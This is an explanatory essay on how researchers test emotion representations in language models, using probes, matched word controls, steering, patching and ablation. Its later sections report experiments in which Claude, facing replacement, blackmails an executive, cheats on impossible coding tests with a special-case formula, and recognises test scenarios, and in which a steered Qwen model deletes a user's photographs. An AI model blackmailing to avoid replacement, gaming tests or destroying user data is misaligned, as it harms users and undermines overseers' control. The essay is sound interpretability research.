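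A probe can score higher simply because its input has more numbers. Barenholtz checked for this with place names by reducing Llama-2-7B's 4,096 numbers to 300, which lowered its score by only 0.01 to 0.02. A tester who trains probes on emotional texts should make the same check.

It also matters which distinctions the model makes better than word vectors do. Llama-2-7B explained 88 percent of the variation in the coordinates of places, compared with 50 to 59 percent for averaged word vectors. But most of its advantage came from putting places in the right country. Within countries, its predicted latitudes correlated with the true values at only 0.35, compared with 0.06 for GloVe word vectors. The equivalent for emotions would be a model that beats the baseline at separating pleasant from unpleasant texts but not threat from frustration. AUCs of 0.90 for the model and 0.62 for word vectors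 on threat against frustration would be better evidence than AUCs of 0.99 and 0.94 on threat against neutral.

AIPsy-Affect would be a good place to start because Keeman checked it with three programs, but not with static embeddings. Static embeddings may associate words like "withdrawal" and "deposits" in the college-fund scenes with bad or good news.

A further check is to remove from the activations whatever the word vectors can predict. The tester fits a linear map B from the average word vector s to the activation x, using training texts only, and keeps the remainder:

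r = x − Bs

If a new probe can still separate the emotions using r, the part of the activation left after the subtraction, it must be using information that isn't a linear function of the average word vector. Barenholtz ran this test on place names, and the share of variation that the Llama-2-7B probe explained fell from 88 percent to between 27 and 39 percent, depending on the word embedding. Removing the same amount of variation along random directions made almost no difference. A large fall for emotions would be hard to interpret. Grief and the vocabulary of grief usually occur together, so the subtraction could remove a real representation of grief along with the word associations.

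### Same words, different situation

The clearest way to separate a situation from its vocabulary is to write two texts that use exactly the same words but differ in whether they imply the emotion. No study has used the following illustrations.

| Group | Text that implies the emotion | Control with the same words |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The bull stays in the field until three. Nora has to cross it at two. She laces her boots by the gate. | The bull stays in the field until two. Nora has to cross it at three. She laces her boots by the gate. |
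| Frustration | Omar wants to drive home. The car is locked. The keys are on the back seat and the shopping is in his hand. He looks through the window. | Omar wants to drive home. The car is locked. The shopping is on the back seat and the keys are in his hand. He looks through the window. |

In each pair, every word appears equally often in both texts, so the texts have the same average word vector. Any score computed from the word counts or the average vector is therefore the same for both, and a baseline that uses such a score has an AUC of exactly 0.5 over a set of these pairs, whatever direction the tester chooses. This also holds for averaged input embeddings, provided that capital letters and punctuation don't change how the model splits the text into tokens.

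Both texts in a pair also end with the same sentence. The tester should take the reading there, so that the last word can't explain a difference. The model has to carry the information about the bull or the keys forward to that sentence.

Word order can still provide a shortcut. The threat text above gives the later time first, so a detector that only checks whether "three" comes before "two" would pass. Half of the pairs should therefore mention Nora first, as in "Nora has to cross the field at two. The bull stays in it until three." The frustration pair has a similar weakness, because a program that counts short phrases could learn that "keys are in his hand" goes with the control. To address this, the test should use many different obstacles, hold some out for testing, and include a baseline that counts phrases.

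Exact pairs are hard to write for threat against frustration because both texts have to be unpleasant. Changing one fact is easier, as in the scene where Ana's gate closes in twenty minutes or her flight leaves in four hours, but it makes the average vectors differ. If "minutes" appears only in threat scenes, the baseline will learn that, so some threat scenes should involve hours, such as one where a trapped diver has four hours of air and the rescuers are five hours away. The tester should check that the static embeddings score close to 0.5 before counting a higher score from the model as evidence.

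Tagliabue and colleagues rewrote 60 conversations containing insults so that the user aimed nearly the same words at themselves instead of the model, for example changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". For the three kinds of mistreatment, the average reading on the pain direction fell from between 0.25 and 0.70 to between −0.15 and 0.19. It fell in 22 to 24 of the 25 models, depending on the kind. The wording alone therefore can't explain the original readings. But the change of target may not explain the whole fall, because a user who insults themselves may also seem to be suffering, which lowers the reading on this direction too.

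If a model fails on the bull pair, it may have misunderstood the times. The tester can check by asking the model separately whether the bull will be in the field when Nora crosses. If the reading rises, the model has combined the words into a situation, but it may represent only the danger and not fear. Measuring both emotion vectors on both pairs would help. The threat vector should rise more than the frustration vector when Nora has to cross with the bull still there, and the frustration vector should rise more when Omar's keys are in the locked car.

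## Testing whether the model uses the representation

Suppose a model passes the test with Nora and the bull, and its threat reading rises only when she has to cross while the bull is still in the field. The activations then contain information about the danger, but the model may not use it.

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between activities, and compared its choices with emotion readings on the words that described each activity. The readings matched the choices about equally well across layers, but adding an emotion vector strongly changed the choices only in the middle layers. In other layers, the emotion information was readable, but changing it had little effect.

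To show use, a tester has to change the representation and see whether the output changes too.

### Three interventions and their controls

**Steering** adds an emotion vector to the activations while the model runs. The tester scales the vector v to length 1, picks the layers and tokens, and replaces each activation x with

x′ = x + α L v

where L is the average length of activations at that layer and α is the strength. If activations have an average length of 100, a strength of 0.05 adds a vector of length 5. The tester then compares the output with an unsteered run.

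Adding any vector as long as the emotion vector to the model's activations might change the output, so the tester repeats the run with random vectors of the same length. This comparison may be too weak, because a random vector often disturbs a model less than a meaningful one. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara therefore rescaled the random vectors until they changed the next-token probabilities as much as the emotion vector did, to within about 3 percent. Testers can also use vectors for unrelated concepts, such as bread or the ocean, to check whether any meaningful vector would have the same effect.

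Steered text also has to stay coherent. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude with a "guilty" vector after a plain greeting, the reply included "I didn't promised to do so". A model that makes such errors may also make odd choices for reasons unrelated to guilt. The tester should report how many steered answers are ungrammatical or off topic, and check that the model can still answer simple factual questions at the same steering strength.

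**Activation patching** copies activations from one run into another:

1. Run the model on a source text, such as a threat scene, and save its activation s at one layer and token.
2. Run it on a target text, such as a frustration scene, and replace the activation x at the same place with s.
3. Let the later layers finish, and see whether the answer moves towards the source.

Suppose the model's score for "fear" minus its score for "annoyance" is 4 on the source, −2 on the target and 1 on the target after patching. The patch has raised the difference by 3, which is half of the 6-point gap between the target and the source.

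Patching can succeed trivially. The next word depends only on the last token's activation after the last layer, so copying that one always reproduces the source's answer. Success at an earlier layer is more informative, but the copied activation still contains everything else about the source text at that point. To test one concept, the tester can copy only the part along its direction:

x′ = x + [(s − x) · v] v

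One control repeats the copy along random directions, and another repeats it along directions for unrelated concepts. A third patches from another text with the same emotion, which should change little. The patched model should also still be able to identify who is in the target scene.

**Ablation** removes something and looks for a loss. To remove a direction, the tester subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

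x′ = x − (x · v) v

Researchers can test whether a model uses an emotion concept's direction by removing that direction from the activations. For example, removing v = (1, 0) from x = (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). If the model uses the direction, removing it should reduce performance more than removing random directions or directions for unrelated concepts that account for as much of the activation. Performance should also drop more on emotional tasks than on others, and the text should stay fluent. A small drop doesn't rule out that the model uses the direction, because another part of the network may carry the same information. Researchers can also switch off a whole layer or a single unit, but this removes much more than one concept.

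### Claude's preferences

For the preference experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities and asked Claude to choose between each pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They compared the model's scores for the answers "A" and "B" and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A larger gap between two ratings means the higher-rated activity is chosen more often. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

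The "blissful" reading on an activity's words had a correlation of 0.71 with the activity's rating, and the "hostile" reading had a correlation of −0.74. But working on something boring had one of the higher "blissful" readings and a rating of only 1,159, while the top-rated activity, admitting uncertainty, had a low "blissful" reading.

The team then added emotion vectors at strength 0.5 to the words of half the activities and left the other half alone. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude had chosen an activity over some rival half the time, it would choose it about 77 percent of the time with "blissful" and 15 percent with "hostile". Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how closely that emotion's readings had tracked the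 ratings. General disruption can't easily explain these effects, since vectors added at the same strength pushed the ratings in opposite directions.

Pleasantness could explain much of this result, though. The more pleasant Claude judged an emotion to be, the more closely its readings tended to track the ratings (a correlation of 0.76). The experiment is therefore good evidence that Claude uses something like valence when it chooses, but weaker evidence that it uses a representation specific to bliss.

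The steering strength is also a problem. When Claude was steered with "blissful" at a strength of 0.3 and asked to describe defrauding elderly people, it called this "a delightful and heartwarming activity", so its reply was still about the fraud. At 0.5, the strength used for the headline figures, the reply was about brightening someone's day and didn't mention fraud. Part of the 212 points may come from steering that impaired Claude's ability to identify the options.

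### Blackmail and reward hacking

The blackmail experiment used much lower strengths. In the main example, Claude plays Alex, a company's email assistant. Alex learns that another system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it never blackmailed anyone.

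To test reward hacking, the team used seven programming tasks whose tests no legitimate solution could pass. One requires a function that adds up lists faster than Python can. Claude can say that the requirement is unrealistic, or it can notice that the numbers in each test list are evenly spaced and cheat with a formula that gives wrong sums for other lists.

| Steering at strength 0.05 | Blackmail in the Alex scenario | Cheating on the list task |
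|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across all seven tasks, cheating rose from about 5 percent to about 70 percent as the steering strength on the "desperate" vector went from −0.1 to +0.1. Over the same range on the "calm" vector, it fell from about 65 percent to about 10 percent. Most of the tasks showed this pattern, though it was unusually clear in the list task.

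Results with other vectors suggest that blackmail probably doesn't just increase with how unpleasant the emotion is. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail. Steering away from "nervous" increased it, and the transcripts showed fewer moral reservations. Steering towards "angry" increased blackmail most at a strength of about 0.025. At 0.1, Claude was so enraged that it exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. This doesn't count as blackmail, so the blackmail rate fell, which would be misleading without the transcripts. Strong steering away from "calm" often led Claude to expose the affair too.

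The team also measured the vectors without steering, on six versions of the scenario with fifty runs each. The versions that produced more blackmail tended to have higher "desperate" readings and lower "calm" ones, even before Claude began to reply. Six versions are weak evidence on their own, but the pattern suggests that the representations contribute to blackmail even without steering. The researchers say these representations are certainly not the only cause of such behaviour.

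### Steering through vocabulary

An emotion vector makes emotion words more likely, and this could be how it changes behaviour. If steering towards "desperate" puts words like "urgent" into Claude's reasoning, Claude may go on to blackmail because texts full of such words tend to continue that way. In one steered run, Claude wrote "It's my only chance to survive" before threatening the executive.

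Some of the evidence counts against this explanation. In the preference experiment, Claude wrote nothing before choosing, so its own words couldn't have influenced the choice. In the team's published example of steering towards "desperate" on the list task, Claude cheated without any visible sign of desperation. Steering away from "calm" did leave visible signs, such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."

A tester can give the steered model's reasoning to an unsteered copy and let it finish. If the copy blackmails as often as the steered model, the written reasoning was enough to produce the behavior. A tester can also build a steering vector from the emotion's name alone, without stories. If that vector has the same effect at the same strength, the word's associations can explain the result.

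The vector might also carry the plots of its source stories. To test this, Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude with it while asking "What just happened?" Claude usually replied that it had no context for the question, sometimes in a tone that matched the vector's emotion. It didn't invent events from the stories.

### Keeman's patching and knockouts

Keeman's patching experiment on the scenes without emotion words is the closest causal test of implied emotion. The model had to name the emotion in a text, and Keeman replaced the model's activation at the colon where the answer begins.

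| What Keeman copied | How often the patch succeeded |
|---|---|
| Between texts with emotion words | 75 to 87.5% |
| Between scenes without emotion words | 44.6 to 62.5% |
| From a text with emotion words to a scene without, same emotion | 87.5% |
| From a text with emotion words to a scene without, different emotion | 100% |

These are the best layers in three of the models, and chance is 12.5 percent. Keeman was struck that copying rage into a grief scene worked more reliably than copying grief into it. Keeman concludes that the patch transfers a signal of emotional importance rather than the particular emotion, and that the model infers the emotion from the scene.

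The data don't support that conclusion well. Keeman defines success as the answer shifting towards the source emotion. By that definition, copying rage into a grief scene succeeds when the answer moves towards rage, which would mean the patch did transfer the particular emotion. For Keeman's reading to be right, the model would have to answer "grief" more often after the patch, and the paper gives no separate count of such answers. The difference between 87.5 and 100 percent also comes from a single failure, one in 8 pairs against none in 17. A failure placed at random among the 25 pairs would land in the group of 8 about a third of the time.

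The second row of the table is more useful. Its percentages and intervals are consistent with 56 pairs, one for each way of copying from one of eight emotions to another. If Keeman ran the test this way, copying between two scenes without emotion words often changed the answer to a different emotion. That would be evidence that the model uses category information when it names an emotion, though the patch could also carry over the topic or a partly computed answer.

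For the knockouts, Keeman switched off one attention or feed-forward layer at a time. In the tuned Llama 3.2 1B, switching off attention at layer 9 reduced accuracy by 52.5 percent on texts with emotion words and by 91.7 percent on scenes without them. Twelve of the model's 16 attention layers were critical for the scenes, meaning that switching off any one of them reduced accuracy by more than 20 percent. (The paper's text once gives 13 instead of 12.) Only one was critical for the texts with emotion words. In the tuned Gemma 2 9B, no single layer was critical for either kind of text.

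Keeman takes this as further support for separate mechanisms for noticing and naming emotion, but both conditions measure naming. A knockout that left the model able to tell emotional scenes from neutral ones, but not to say which emotion they implied, would be much better evidence. The scenes are also harder, so any damage may reduce accuracy more on them. Running the same knockouts on an equally hard question about topic would show whether the damage is specific to emotion.

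### Emotion circuits

*Do LLMs "Feel"?* studies how a model expresses emotions rather than how it recognises them. The researchers told Llama 3.2 3B to reply to everyday events with anger, fear or one of four other emotions. They derived a vector for each emotion from the activations just before the reply, subtracting the average over the six emotions for the same event. They then removed the instruction and added the vectors to the model's activations as it replied to new events. GPT-4o-mini judged that 91 percent of these replies expressed the intended emotion. The rate was lowest for surprise, at 68 percent.

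Only the instructions name an emotion, not the events, so the vector may work like a hidden version of the instruction "reply in anger". That doesn't require the model to have recognised anything in the event.

The researchers then searched for the neurons and attention heads (the separate parts of an attention unit) that push activations along each emotion vector. Switching off two to four of these neurons per layer greatly reduced activation along the vector, while switching off random ones hardly changed it. This result is partly circular, since they selected the neurons for pushing along the same vector they then measured. Their other test, which doesn't have this problem, boosted a network of about 560 neurons and heads that they call an emotion circuit. The model then replied in the intended style 99.65 percent of the time, slightly more often than when they asked for that style directly.

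The result is much weaker in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering produced happiness and surprise in over 92 percent of replies, but anger in 0.6 percent and fear in none. Boosting the circuits at double strength raised fear to 41 percent and anger to 18 percent, and the average across all six emotions was 66 percent. The researchers suspect that safety training makes Qwen harder to steer toward negative emotions. If so, a model may represent fear even when steering fails to produce it.

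In Qwen, switching off one random attention head per layer lowered the emotion reading by 129, more than the average of 107 for the heads the researchers had selected. With eight heads per layer, the selected heads had the larger effect (512 against 323). The paper describes random interventions as negligible, which is true for Qwen's neurons but not for its attention heads.

### Whether a model reports what was added

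*All Quiet on the Neural Front* tests whether simply asking the model works. Ferrara added the pain direction from *The Pain Axis* to three open models while they did neutral tasks, then asked them what, if anything, had changed. They could choose pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing. As a control, each model also saw its altered answer without the direction added, to test how much it could infer from the text alone.

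The models almost never named the pain. In the two smaller ones, the highest count in any condition was 4 of 120 trials, and the altered text alone produced 3 of 120. Qwen2.5-32B named it in none of 2,880 trials. Keeping the vector on while the model answered, at about the strength used in the original work, raised the rate to at most 1.9 percent.

Yet a probe at the point where the report begins separated pain from sadness with at least 98 percent accuracy. The pain vector also changed behaviour. Given a choice between deleting the user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 percent of trials with the pain vector and 16 to 29 percent with the sadness vector. So a model can contain a representation and act on it without reporting it, and its denial is poor evidence that it lacks the representation.

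The same study shows why researchers should check a vector's name against its effects. When Ferrara had a model continue the words "I feel:", the pain vector produced terms like "guilty", "ashamed" and "worthless", appearing in as many as ten out of ten completions as the strength rose. None of the 160 completions contained words for physical pain. At least in that test, the vector's effect was closer to self-reproach than to pain.

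### The dispute over "functional emotions"

Sofroniew and colleagues base the phrase "functional emotions" on their causal results. Gross and co-authors objected in June 2026 that these states do only part of what emotions do in animals.

Anthropic's paper says that functional emotions "may work quite differently from human emotions" and don't imply any subjective experience. It notes that Claude has no heartbeat or hormones, and that the emotion vectors are local and not tied to any one character. An animal's fear, by contrast, prepares its body and usually outlasts its cause. The steering experiments show only that adding these vectors changes what Claude chooses and does, whether or not "emotion" is the right word.

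### Threat or frustration in particular

Most of these results don't show that a model uses threat and frustration as separate concepts. If Keeman is right that patches carry only emotional importance, a patch would be just as likely to succeed with either concept. The "desperate" vector doesn't clearly belong to one of them, since it increases misbehaviour both in the blackmail scenario, where harm is minutes away, and in the programming tasks, where the goal is blocked. Steering Claude towards "afraid", "angry" or "desperate" each made it respond more harshly to unlikely claims in Anthropic's test.

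Removing the vector for "nervous", a threat emotion, increased blackmail, whereas removing the one for "desperate" reduced it. This is better evidence that Claude uses more than an emotion's unpleasantness, but it compares only two vectors on one behaviour, and neither vector is for frustration.

A direct test could use the two versions of Ana's train scene. The tester copies only the part of the activations that lies along the difference between the threat and frustration vectors, from the version with the closing gate into the one with the stopped train, and asks the model what Ana is feeling. If the model uses this representation, its answer should move from annoyance towards fear. Both scenes are unpleasant and important to Ana, so a general signal of importance could not produce the change.

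To test behaviour, the tester needs two actions that the emotions should affect differently. Suppose an agent is about to overwrite a file and also has a check that keeps failing. Without steering, it asks for confirmation before overwriting in 40 of 100 runs and skips the check in 20. The tester might predict that a threat vector will raise confirmation requests to 70 and leave skipped checks near 20, while a frustration vector will leave confirmation requests near 40 and raise skipped checks to 55. Random vectors that disturb the model equally should change neither number much. If both emotion vectors raise both numbers, the tester has shown only that the model uses something the two vectors have in common.
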